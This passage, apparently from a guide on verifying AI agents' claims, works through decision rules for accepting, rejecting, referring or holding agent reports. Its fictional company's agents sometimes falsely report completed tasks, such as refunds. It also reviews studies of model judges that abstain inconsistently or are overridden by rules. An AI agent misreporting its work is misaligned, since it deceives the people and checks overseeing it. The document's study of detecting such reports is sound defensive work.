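| Reject at or above | False accusations | Missed falsehoods | Total cost | Total if a miss costs $800 | Total if an accusation costs $80 |
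|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 150 | 175 | $76,000 | $146,000 | $82,000 |
| 60 | 950 | 50 | $58,000 | $78,000 | $96,000 |
| 40 | 1,550 | 10 | $66,000 | $70,000 | $128,000 |

The best of these cut-offs falls to 40 if we double the harm assigned to a missed falsehood, and rises to 80 if we instead double the harm assigned to a false accusation.

The two-action rule needs a probability, and a score is not a probability. For example, a report that scores 70 here has a 14% chance of being false. The company can still use the scores if it knows how often reports with a given score turn out to be false. *Recalibration* means working this out from labelled examples and converting each score to a probability. When a classifier's scores are too extreme but still rank cases correctly, Elkan similarly recommends finding by experiment the score that corresponds to the desired probability.

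The labelled examples may have a different base rate from the reports the company receives. In its calibration set of 100 false and 100 true reports, about 25 of the false ones and 8 of the true ones would score between 60 and 79, so the odds that a report in that band is false would be about 3 to 1. Those odds assume that false and true reports are equally common. Among real reports, the starting odds of a report being false are 1 to 19, so the corrected odds are about 3 to 19, a probability of 14%. Elkan proves a general version of this correction, which holds as long as only the base rate has changed.

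Recalibration is less reliable when the task changes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested 13 model judges on eight kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and summarising. They recalibrated each judge's scores on one kind of task and applied the same conversion to another. With Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the labelled examples, the conversion did harm in 34% of transfers. A simpler method that used 16 labelled examples from the new task did harm in 9%. These rates are rough, because most of the judges were small open models and each test used only 24 items. But Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee well-calibrated scores on a new task from unlabelled data alone without assumptions about how the tasks are related, because two tasks can produce identical scores and still differ in which answers are correct.

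Recalibration also can't add information that the score lacks. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. Exactly 80% of its answers are correct, and the rest all confuse minutes with hours. The confidence is perfectly calibrated, but no cut-off can separate the wrong answers from the right ones, although someone who read the answers could do so easily. If the model had instead reported 0.9, correcting this to 0.8 would make the probabilities more accurate without changing any of the company's decisions, because the implied chance of falsehood would rise from 10% to 20%, and both are above the 9.1% threshold. In the paper's experiments too, more accurate probabilities did not always lead to better decisions about which answers to review.

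### When the costs are guesses

Few companies can put a figure as exact as $400 on the cost of a missed falsehood. They can still use the rule if every plausible figure leads to the same decision. The odds that a flagged report is false are 9 to 19, so the company should reject it if a missed falsehood costs more than 2.1 times as much as a false accusation. The odds that a passed report is false are 1 to 171, so the company should accept it if a missed falsehood costs less than 171 times as much. The company estimates the ratio at ten, but any ratio between 2.1 and 171 would lead to the same two decisions.

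The best cut-off on the score is more sensitive to the costs, but misjudging them moderately adds little expense. Suppose the company keeps its cut-off of 60 when a missed falsehood really costs $800. It pays $78,000, which is 11% more than the $70,000 it could have paid. If a false accusation really costs $80, it pays 17% more than it needs to.

A manager who can't estimate the harm from either error may still be able to name the lowest probability of a false report at which she would have the task redone. That probability implies how harmful she considers one error relative to the other. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on evaluating medical tests, gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. The odds at 20% are 1 to 4, so he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

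The same method calculates a test's *net benefit*, which is the number of correct detections minus the number of false alarms weighted by the odds at the threshold. The company's odds are 1 to 10, so its check has a net benefit of 450 − 950/10 = 355, which makes it as useful as a check that caught 355 false reports and raised no false alarms. Calculating net benefit for a range of thresholds shows where the check is worth using, without anyone having to decide exactly how much harm each error does.

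Sensitivity analysis works badly when a few errors are disastrous. Suppose one missed falsehood in 1,000 causes a loss of $1 million and the others cost $400 each. The average cost is then about $1,400, which lowers the threshold to 2.8%, and the company should start rejecting reports that score between 40 and 59. But a record of 50 missed falsehoods has about a 95% chance of containing no such loss, so a range of costs based on past incidents would probably be too low.

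It also can't determine whose costs should count. If the deployer pays for false accusations while its customers suffer most of the harm from missed falsehoods, a threshold based on the deployer's own costs will be too high for the customers. Doubling or halving the deployer's figures doesn't correct for harm that those figures omit.

### Capping one error instead of pricing both

Sometimes nobody can reasonably put a number on the harm from an error, such as damage to a reputation or the loss of a scientific discovery. The main alternative is a *Neyman-Pearson rule*, named after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who worked on statistical tests in the 1930s. It sets a maximum for one error rate and minimizes the other within that limit. They proved in their best-known theorem that the ideal rule rejects when the likelihood ratio is above a fixed value. The two-action rule does this too, so the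 two approaches differ only in how they choose the value.

If the company limited its false-alarm rate to 2%, it would have to raise the cut-off in the table to 80. It would then flag 150 of the 9,500 true reports (1.6%) and miss 175 of the 500 false ones (35%). The company can set this limit without knowing the base rate or the cost of either error.

The limit still implies a price for a false accusation. Lowering the cut-off to 60 would catch 125 more false reports but also make 800 more false accusations. If a missed falsehood costs $400, the company is right to refuse that trade only if a false accusation costs at least $62.50. Anyone who sets a limit should work out this implied price and ask whether it is plausible. A limit on one error can also leave the other very high, but *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) shows that a deployer can control both if the check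 may leave some cases undecided.

A cut-off that keeps the error rate within a limit on a calibration set can still exceed that limit on new data. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets and chose a cut-off for each that kept the error rate in the sample at or below 5%. The true error rate was above 5% for about half of these cut-offs, because the error rate in a sample is as likely to be below the true rate as above it.

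Their solution is to choose a stricter cut-off. The deployer takes *n* true declarations that played no part in building the check and sorts them by score. If the cut-off is the *k*-th lowest score, and the check flags only scores above it, the probability that the true false-alarm rate exceeds the limit α is at most

Σ (from j = k to n) of C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j)

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* items from *n*. The deployer uses the smallest *k* that brings this sum below an acceptable risk, such as 5%. With the company's 100 true reports and a limit of 5%, *k* is 99, so only one of the 100 may score above the cut-off. If five did, the company would appear to meet the limit but could easily be exceeding it.

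The method needs at least 59 true declarations to guarantee a 5% limit with 95% confidence, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%. It assumes that the declarations are independent and come from the same population as future ones, so the guarantee may fail if claims are clustered or the agent changes.

### One-sided verification

A recent experiment applies this approach to mathematical proofs. AI systems can now propose proofs faster than experts can read them, and on hard problems few are valid. Rejecting a valid proof may lose a discovery, so Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, limit the share of valid proofs that a check may reject and try to reject as many invalid ones as possible within that limit. Experts read whatever passes.

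In the OSVerify system, a model first splits a solution into smaller parts and looks for possible errors in the whole and in each part. A model then judges each proposed error 16 times as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The solution's score is the largest number of "serious" votes that any single error receives. The comparison method, *voting*, has a model judge the whole solution 16 times and counts the votes to reject.

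Nie and colleagues deliberately used fairly weak models, to imitate problems that are too hard for the checker to solve itself. This table shows the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b when it could reject at most 5% of valid ones:

| Test set | Valid and invalid solutions | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition problems) | 50 and 58 | 38% | 70% | 90% |
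| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 37 and 163 | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35 and 59 | 36% | 58% | 62% |

On average, OSVerify reduced the number of invalid solutions that experts would have to read by 46% compared with voting, and by 57% after the researchers trained the second step further. This reduction matters most when valid solutions are rare. If one solution in 20 were valid, at the Putnam100 rates an expert would read about 13 solutions for each valid one found with voting, and about seven with OSVerify.

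These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose each cut-off using the same solutions they used to measure the result. The test sets are also small. With 35 or 37 valid solutions, a 5% limit allows a method to reject only one of them. Even if a method rejected none of the 50 valid solutions in Putnam100, its true rate of rejecting valid solutions could be as high as 6%.

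The researchers addressed part of this problem in a further test on Putnam100. They used Tong and colleagues' type of calculation to set the cut-offs on 100 valid solutions to other problems, accepting a 10% risk of exceeding the limit:

| Limit on rejecting valid solutions | Method | Valid solutions rejected | Invalid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Voting | 0 of 50 | 0 of 58 |
| 5% | OSVerify | 2 of 50 | 45 of 58 |
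| 10% | Voting | 1 of 50 | 17 of 58 |
| 10% | OSVerify | 3 of 50 | 47 of 58 |

At the 5% limit, voting could not reject any solutions. At least two of the 100 valid solutions had received all 16 votes to reject, so even a unanimous vote was not strong enough evidence. OSVerify kept most of its advantage.

Another weakness of the Putnam100 results is that all the valid solutions are official ones, while models wrote all the invalid ones, so a checker might do somewhat better by telling the two writing styles apart. That could explain part of the large improvement from extra training on this set. It can't explain OSVerify's advantage over voting on Hard2Verify, where models wrote both the valid and the invalid solutions and the extra training didn't help.

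### What a threshold cannot buy

Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and when falsehoods are very rare, every threshold may perform poorly. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with a hypothetical screening of 10,000 government employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumes an accuracy index (equivalent to AUROC) of 0.90, higher than the council thought the evidence on polygraphs could justify.

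| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of failures who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The strict threshold wrongly flags 1,559 fewer loyal employees but misses six more spies. It classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly, but clearing everyone without a test would classify 99.9% correctly.

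The strict threshold catches two spies and accuses 39 loyal employees, so it is better than clearing everyone only if missing a spy is at least 20 times as bad as a false accusation. The sensitive threshold is better than the strict one only if missing a spy is at least 260 times as bad. A government might well accept either ratio, since one spy can do enormous damage.

At either threshold, a person who fails the test is still probably not a spy. Failing the sensitive test multiplies the odds by five and failing the strict one by about 51, but the odds start at 1 to 999. If the group screened contained more spies, a person who failed would be more likely to be one, but the test would still miss the same share of them. An agency would need a more accurate test to reduce both kinds of error at once. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for screening employees at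 the US Department of Energy's laboratories. It also warned that too much faith in the test could lead agencies to relax their other security measures, which would make each missed spy more dangerous.

The council advised agencies that used the polygraph anyway to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, and never as grounds for action against an employee. Doctors similarly often follow a positive result on an imperfect screening test with a more accurate examination, but the council noted that no such examination existed for the polygraph.

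## Choosing what happens when a verdict is inconclusive

So far, the fictional company's check has either flagged a report or passed it. Many real checks can also return "inconclusive". Even a clear verdict can leave the company unsure, since a flagged report has only a 32% chance of being false. In either case, the company can accept the report, reject it, or pay someone to investigate.

### Why a check reaches no verdict

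Suppose an agent reports that it has refunded a customer. A check on that report can end without an answer for several reasons, and each calls for a different response:

| Reason | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence found | The payment log for that day is missing | Look for another record, such as a bank statement |
| Conflicting evidence | The payment log shows a refund, but the customer's account doesn't | Find out which record is newer or more reliable |
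| Claim too vague to test | The agent wrote that the matter was "taken care of" | Ask for a specific statement |
| Check failed to run | The model judge timed out | Run it again |
| A rule overrode the judge | The judge answered "true", but the software discarded the answer because it cited no record | Look at the judge's answer and at the rule |

Finding no evidence can sometimes settle a verdict. A refund missing from the payment log is strong evidence that the agent's report of it is false if the log is complete, but very weak evidence if the log often loses entries. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) distinguishes the two situations when checking scientific claims. Its system splits a claim into conditions and marks each one as supported, contradicted or missing evidence. One contradicted condition refutes the claim if that condition is essential, but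 missing evidence leaves the claim undecided.

An inconclusive verdict can also be evidence in its own right. Suppose the company tries a new check that can return all three verdicts, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Inconclusive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False reports | 375 | 25 | 100 | 500 |
| True reports | 475 | 8,550 | 475 | 9,500 |
| Share that are false | 44% | 0.3% | 17% | 5% |

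The new check is inconclusive for 20% of false reports and 5% of true ones, perhaps because agents that didn't finish a task leave fewer records. The likelihood ratio is four, so an inconclusive verdict raises the chance that a report is false from 5% to 17%. A server crash that interrupts checks at random has a likelihood ratio of one, so the chance stays at 5%. If the company's software stores both outcomes as "inconclusive", the company can't tell which probability applies. Some failures aren't random, though. A judge might time out more often on long, messy runs, which the company can check using the calibration set.

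### When a rule overrides the judge

Sometimes the judge reaches a decision and the surrounding software discards it. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, traced how often this happened in an automated fact-checker. The judge, a small open model, read up to eight passages and answered "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information". The software then applied several rules. One accepted "supported" only if the judge had marked at least one passage as supporting the claim. If an answer broke a rule, the software changed it to "not enough information".

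The researchers tested 293 claims. In one part of the study, they let the system search only small collections of evidence that human annotators had selected, so that it would almost certainly find what it needed. It still returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had labelled as supported or refuted. The judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It declined to decide in 15 of those 33 cases, and the rules overturned its decision in the other 18.

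In five of those 18 cases, the judge had correctly reasoned that the claim was false but then entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule detected the contradiction but could only discard the answer. If the software had worked out the verdict from the judge's ratings of the passages, it would have been right all five times.

The most damaging rule applied to claims about what somebody had said. The software looked for words such as "said" or "declared", then had the model confirm who had made the statement and when. This rule discarded ten verdicts, seven of them correct. It reviewed a claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states", for example, because the software mistook "states" for a verb of speaking.

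The rules discarded 24 verdicts. Ten of these had been correct, and "not enough information" was the right answer in only five cases. On the 100 claims that came from real fact-checking organisations, the rules reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65. Answering "refuted" every time would have got 66 right. Pavlíček and colleagues still don't recommend abandoning such rules, because a verdict that nobody can trace to a source is of little use to a reader. They recommend recording the judge's answer both before and after the rules apply, so that readers can tell whether the judge itself answered "not enough information" or the rules overruled it.

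The judge's own 15 abstentions seem to reflect a strict standard of proof. The judge did not accept a passage describing a film as science fiction as proof that the film was not horror, or a story's origin on a satirical website as proof that the story was false. More searching would not have helped, but clearer instructions about which inferences to accept might have. When the researchers gave ten models identical passages to judge, the number of abstentions ranged from 17 to 82 out of 215 claims, and most came from the judges rather than the rules. These results are exploratory, partly because the researchers had used the same claims while developing the system.

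### Chow's rule

An expert can settle an undecided case, and *Chow's rule*, which C. K. Chow analyzed in a 1970 paper, determines when consulting one is worth the cost. Its simplest form assumes that the expert is always right. As in the two-action rule, accepting a report costs *p* × C_miss on average and rejecting it costs (1 − *p*) × C_accusation. Referring it to the expert costs *r*.

Accepting is cheaper than referring when *p* is below *r* / C_miss, and rejecting is cheaper than referring when *p* is above 1 − *r* / C_accusation. The company's expert charges $15, so the company should accept reports when *p* is below 15/400, or 3.75%, reject them when *p* is above 1 − 15/40, or 62.5%, and refer the rest.

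Under the two-action rule, the company rejected every report its original check flagged, and its total cost was $58,000. A flagged report has a 32% chance of being false, which is in the middle band, so the company should refer it instead. Referring all 1,400 flagged reports costs $21,000, and the 50 false reports that passed the check cost another $20,000, for a total of $41,000.

The suspicion scores from that check allow a finer division:

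| Score | Share that are false | Cost to accept | Cost to reject | Cost to refer | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 68% | $274 | $13 | $15 | Reject |
| 60–79 | 14% | $54 | $35 | $15 | Refer |
| 40–59 | 6% | $25 | $38 | $15 | Refer |
| 0–39 | 0.1% | $0.50 | $40 | $15 | Accept |

The costs are averages per report. This policy sends 1,565 reports to the expert and costs about $33,500 in total. It also changes what happens to reports that score between 40 and 59, which the company previously accepted without further review.

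The middle band shrinks as the expert's price rises, and it vanishes when the two limits meet:

r = (C_miss × C_accusation) / (C_miss + C_accusation) = 16,000 / 440 ≈ $36

At that price both limits equal 9.1%, the threshold of the two-action rule. A report with a 9.1% chance of being false costs the company about $36 on average whether it accepts or rejects it, so even a perfect answer can't save more than that. This maximum rises only slightly if a missed falsehood costs more. If one cost $800, the band would vanish at $38. The maximum can't exceed $40, however much a missed falsehood costs, because the company can always reject the report for $40 or less.

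A referral can cost more than the expert's fee because of the wait. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models this by adding a holding cost for every case in the expert's queue. If each day of waiting cost the company $10 and the expert had a three-day backlog, a referral would cost $45, including the fee. The company should then stop referring reports and go back to the 9.1% threshold until the backlog clears.

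At the other extreme, Abdaljalil and colleagues assume in their theoretical analysis that abstaining carries no penalty. Taken literally, that would stretch the middle band from 0% to 100%, and the system should abstain whenever it has any doubt. Their experiments avoid this by varying the share of claims the system must decide. They find that withholding the least confident verdicts considerably reduces the error rate among the rest, but somebody still has to deal with the withheld cases.

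The rule also changes when the expert can be wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that referring every case the model is most uncertain about is then no longer best, because the expert may do badly on the same cases. If the expert's mistakes cost the company an average of $5 per referred report, a referral effectively costs $20, and the band narrows to between 5% and 50%.

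### Choosing a default

An expert may be unavailable or unable to answer before the decision is due. The company then needs a *default verdict* for declarations that no check has settled. It can count them as true ("accept unless refuted") or as false ("reject unless confirmed").

A system has a default for inconclusive verdicts even if nobody chose one. A script that blocks only reports marked "false" accepts the inconclusive ones, and a script that releases only reports marked "true" rejects them. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) makes a similar point about deciding whether ordinary code or a model judge should test a rule. If a financial firm must disclose "material" conflicts of interest, and nobody asks a model judge whether a conflict is material, the code may approve any disclosure that mentions a conflict. The firm is then certified as compliant even though nobody assessed materiality.

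The better default depends partly on the base rate. This table applies the 9.1% threshold to the streams of declarations from the earlier comparison, both for a check that crashed at random and for an inconclusive verdict from the company's new check:

| Stream of declarations | Chance false after a random crash | Cheaper default | Chance false after an inconclusive verdict | Cheaper default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
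| Telecom tasks | 0.4% | Accept | 1.6% | Accept |
| Fictional company | 5% | Accept | 17% | Reject |
| Retail tasks | 12% | Reject | 35% | Reject |
| Claims of a complete file review | 53% | Reject | 82% | Reject |

The company should therefore use different defaults for the two kinds of inconclusive result. With the new check, its errors cost $69,000 if it rejects flagged reports and accepts inconclusive ones, but $48,000 if it rejects both. Sending only the inconclusive reports to the expert would reduce the total to about $37,600, and sending the flagged ones as well would reduce it to about $31,400.

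The right choice also depends on whether the company can undo a mistake. Suppose it can reverse a wrongly accepted report within a week, so that a missed falsehood costs only $60. The threshold rises to 40%, and the company should accept the new check's inconclusive reports after all. For an action that nobody can undo, such as deleting a customer's data, even $400 may be far too low an estimate of the cost of a missed falsehood, and the company should require confirmation first. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that handing a case to someone else is most valuable before the agent has committed itself, and may become less valuable as side effects accumulate. Rejecting a report can also be irreversible, for example if it makes the customer miss a deadline. If the company can delay both accepting and rejecting, it may do better to hold the report open for later evidence.

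The two defaults also burden different people. If the company accepts an unconfirmed refund report that turns out to be false, the customer has to notice that the money never arrived. If it rejects the report, an employee has to do the work again. As with the threshold, a company that counts only its own costs will lean too far towards "accept unless refuted".

### Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act

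The EU's AI Act applies "reject unless confirmed" to one kind of AI statement, the identification of a person by a remote biometric system, such as software that matches faces on camera against a database. Under Article 14(5), as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If one of them confirms the match and the other can't tell, the deployer may not act on it.

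The Act requires two people to confirm a match because an incorrect one can have "significant consequences" for the person identified, according to recital 73 in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The recital allows one of the two to be the system's operator. Requiring both to agree means that some correct matches will not be confirmed. If each reviewer independently confirmed 90% of correct matches, only 81% would lead to action.

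The rule applies only to the high-risk systems listed in point 1(a) of the Act's Annex III, which excludes software that just confirms that people are who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a phone. EU or national law can also set aside the two-person requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could do some of its worst damage. Mishcon de Reya reproduces this exception in full.

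The requirement does not apply yet. The obligations for this group of systems apply from 2 December 2027 under *Article 113*, as amended by the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU adopted in July 2026.

### Is an inconclusive verdict an error?

Forensic scientists have argued for years about how to treat inconclusive verdicts. An examiner who compares two handwriting samples or two cartridge cases may report that they come from the same source, that they come from different sources, or that the comparison is inconclusive. Researchers who measure examiners' error rates using samples of known origin must decide how to count the inconclusive answers.

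Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that an inconclusive answer is a mistake when the samples contain enough information for a conclusion, and that leaving such mistakes out of the error count makes examiners look too reliable. Biedermann and Kotsoglou, who criticise the argument, identify this idea of an "erroneous inconclusive" as its core. Hal Arkes and Jonathan Koehler replied that an inconclusive answer can't be an error, because the examiner who gives one hasn't claimed anything about where the samples came from. To call the answer wrong, someone first has to decide which answer the examiner should have given, and knowing where the samples came from isn't enough to decide that.

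Refusing to decide can be the best choice available. Chow's rule implies this, and *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?* (Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues, 2019) argues it from decision theory. But *How to make better forensic decisions* shows that allowing inconclusive verdicts also affects measured accuracy. The hardest cases go undecided, so examiners look more accurate than they would if they had to decide every case, and they could achieve a very low error rate by answering only the easy questions.

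The choice of convention can matter a lot. In a study of handwriting examiners, 86 people made 3,713 decisions about samples by different writers and wrongly concluded 114 times that one person had written both. Another 547 decisions were inconclusive.

| Treatment of the 547 inconclusive decisions | Calculation | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Included in the total but not as errors | 114 / 3,713 | 3.1% |
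| Left out altogether | 114 / 3,166 | 3.6% |
| All counted as errors | 661 / 3,713 | 17.8% |

The study reported an error rate of 3.1%. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that this effectively counts inconclusive decisions as correct, and argued for 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that their study doesn't count inconclusives as correct when it calculates how often examiners rightly exclude a match. Readers therefore need that rate as well as the 3.1% to see how many decisions were inconclusive. The 17.8% is an upper limit, since Dror and Scurich would count only unjustified inconclusives as errors.

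The gap can be much larger. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes a study of cartridge cases in which examiners made three false identifications but gave inconclusive answers to 37% of the comparisons between different weapons. Counting those inconclusive answers as errors raises the examiners' error rate on these comparisons from almost zero to more than a third.

The company's new check has the same problem. It passes 25 of the 500 false reports and is inconclusive on another 100, so its miss rate is 5%, 6.3% or 25% under the three conventions. For a deployer, the default determines which rate applies. If the company accepts inconclusive reports, it treats 125 false reports as true, so its miss rate is 25%. If it rejects them, the miss rate is 5%, but the share of true reports it rejects rises from 5% to 10%. A deployer should ask the supplier of a check for the full table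 of verdicts and calculate the error rates that follow from its own default.

### Getting a model judge to abstain

A deployer who uses a model judge could try to apply Chow's rule by writing the limits into the prompt. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether models follow such an instruction by giving short factual questions to 12 versions of four small open models. The prompt told each model to abstain if the probability that its answer was correct fell below a stated threshold, and explained how the scoring rewarded this.

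With a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models more cautious, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. Some models also declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a stricter one, which shouldn't happen if their confidence in the answer stayed the same.

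Different wordings of the 75% rule produced abstention rates from 10% to 35%. A sentence that permitted abstention without mentioning a threshold produced a rate of 55%. So a judge may often return "inconclusive" only because of how the prompt offers that option.

Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model. Moon used a second prompt to have the model assess whether its answer was correct, recalibrated this assessment with labelled examples, and compared the result with the threshold in ordinary code. The models then answered less often as the threshold rose, as they should, with 46% of questions answered at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But when Moon calibrated the scores on one set of questions and applied them to a harder-to-predict set, the results at 75% were worse than abstaining every time. A deployer can reasonably keep the thresholds in code and have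 the judge supply only a score, as long as the calibration examples come from the same kind of work the judge will score.

These were small models answering trivia questions, not judges checking declarations. Moon notes that in an earlier study, four leading commercial models did abstain more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they would still have scored better by never answering.

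Larger AI judges may abstain more without giving more reliable verdicts. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave judges 300 claims with the relevant evidence. A model with 9 billion parameters was right about 186 of them, and a model three times as large from the same family was right about 156. Larger models abstained much more, and the verdicts they did give were right no more often. The researchers also tested the judges with only unrelated passages. A judge that relied on the evidence would always have abstained, but the judges still gave verdicts on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have been correct, because a model can remember facts from its training.

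More abstention is worthwhile only if the errors it prevents would cost more than the extra abstentions. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) compares the two by expressing the cost of an abstention as a fraction of the cost of a wrong decision. Removing the randomness from one judge's output reduced its wrong decisions by 12.8 percentage points but increased its abstentions by 14.7 points. On these estimates, the change is worthwhile if an abstention costs less than 87% as much as an error. The statistical uncertainty is large, however, and the data clearly support the change only below about 17%. The company's $15 referral is 4% of the cost of a missed falsehood but 38% of the cost of a false accusation. If the company's judge behaved the same way, the extra abstentions would clearly be worthwhile for preventing missed falsehoods, but much less certainly for preventing false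 accusations.

If the agent has to stop work until someone resolves the case, abstaining on a sound action can do as much harm as rejecting it. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) warn in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* that a check which blocks too much good work puts pressure on deployers to switch it off.

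## Keeping a claim open until the truth is known

The company can accept a report, reject it or refer it to an expert, all of which settle the matter now. If better evidence will arrive anyway, the company can instead record the claim as *pending* and treat it as neither true nor false until then. Pending status is a decision about what to do next rather than a description of what a check found, so the company can apply it to a flagged report as well as an inconclusive one.

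Holding a claim open makes sense only if the truth will become known, the company can wait until then, and it can undo whatever it does in the meantime. Claims about refunds usually qualify, because bank records soon show whether the money moved. A claim that some code will never fail under heavy use may not qualify, because the company might never find out whether it is true. If an agent reports that it has closed a security hole, leaving the server online while the claim is pending could let an intruder copy data, which nobody can reverse. Taking the server offline for a day would be a safer way to wait.

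### What a pending record contains

A pending claim needs a record that tells other people what they may do with it. For a flagged refund report, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | "I refunded $120 to the customer's card on 3 March" |
| Probability that it is false | 32% on 3 March, based on the check's flag |
| What would settle it | An entry in the bank's weekly file, or a complaint from the customer |
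| Permitted uses | Tell the customer that someone is confirming the refund; don't close the ticket or pay again |
| Owner | A named employee on the refunds team |
| Expiry | 10 March; if nothing has settled the claim by then, reject it |

The exact wording matters because evidence can easily confirm a looser version of the claim. If the record said only "refund handled", a log entry showing that the agent had requested a refund would seem to settle it. The probability needs a date because it changes when new evidence arrives or when expected evidence doesn't.

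In *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, Zong and Zhang (2026) propose similar records for research papers. Each evaluation would identify the claim examined, the version of the paper, and how thorough the check was. Someone who checked one step of a proof could say only "I checked this component", which would keep many shallow endorsements from outweighing one detailed audit.

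### How long to wait

The company should hold a claim if

daily cost of delay × days + expected cost of the errors that remain < cost of the best immediate action

If no expert is available, the best immediate action on a flagged report is to reject it, which costs $27 on average. If each day of delay costs $2 and the truth is certain to be known at the end of the wait, waiting a week costs $14 and is better than rejecting the report immediately. Waiting is worthwhile for up to 13 days, which cost $26.

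The $15 expert shortens the longest worthwhile wait to seven days. The limit also depends on how suspicious the report is:

| Score | Cheaper of accepting and rejecting | Longest wait without an expert | Longest wait with an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | $13 | 6 days | 6 days |
| 60–79 | $35 | 17 days | 7 days |
| 40–59 | $25 | 12 days | 7 days |
| 0–39 | $0.50 | None | None |

Waiting often settles only some of the claims. Suppose all 1,400 flagged reports concern refunds. Each week, a bank file confirms 80% of the true reports that are still open, and complaints expose 20% of the false ones. After one week, the company has confirmed 760 reports and found 90 to be false, which leaves 550 open. If it then rejects those 550, it wrongly rejects 190 true ones, at an average cost of about $5 per flagged report. The delay adds $14, bringing the total to $19, which is better than rejecting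 every flagged report immediately but worse than paying the expert.

The company can apply the same rule again at the end of the week. Rejecting one of the 550 open reports costs $13.80 on average, and another week's delay would cost $14, so the company should stop waiting.

### Why early results mislead

In the refund example, true reports get settled faster than false ones. Anyone who counts only settled reports will therefore get the wrong idea of how many are false:

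| Weeks elapsed | Confirmed true | Found false | False share of settled reports | False share of open reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 760 | 90 | 11% | 65% |
| 2 | 912 | 162 | 15% | 88% |
| 4 | 948 | 266 | 22% | 99% |

The real share is 32%. A manager who looked after one week might conclude that the check's precision had fallen to 11%, even though two-thirds of the reports still open were false. Statisticians call the open cases *censored* because observation stopped before their outcomes were known. The problem resembles verification bias, except that many of the missing answers will eventually be known.

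Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for studies that end while some patients are still alive, can use open cases without guessing their outcomes. Suppose the company has one batch of 1,400 flagged reports from two weeks ago and an identical batch from one week ago. It has found 252 of the 2,800 reports to be false, or 9%, but half of them have had only one week in which to be exposed. The survival calculation takes each week of a report's life separately:

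1. In their first week, 180 of the 2,800 reports turned out to be false (6.4%), and 1,100 (39.3%) were still open at the end of it.
2. Only the older batch has been through a second week. Of its 550 open reports, 72 turned out to be false (13.1%).
3. The share found false within two weeks is therefore 6.4% + 39.3% × 13.1%, or 11.6%.

About 23% of reports remain open after two weeks, so the final share of false reports must be between 12% and 35% if the newer batch behaves like the older one. The calculation has to treat confirmed reports as settled. If the company instead entered them as censored, the best-known survival method, which Kaplan and Meier published in 1958, would give 19%.

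A *delayed-feedback model* can narrow that range by also estimating how quickly each kind of claim gets settled. Olivier Chapelle published an influential one in 2014 for online advertising, where people may buy a product weeks after clicking on its advertisement. His model treats a click without a purchase as a possible future sale that becomes less likely as time passes.

The company can make a simple version of this correction. If old, fully settled cases show that 20% of false reports and 80% of true ones are settled in the first week, then 90 exposed falsehoods imply 90 / 0.20 = 450 false reports, and 760 confirmations imply 760 / 0.80 = 950 true ones. This gives the correct share of false reports, 32%. The two estimates should add up to the 1,400 reports the company is holding. If they don't, the settlement speeds have probably changed, perhaps because the bank now sends its file later.

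### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

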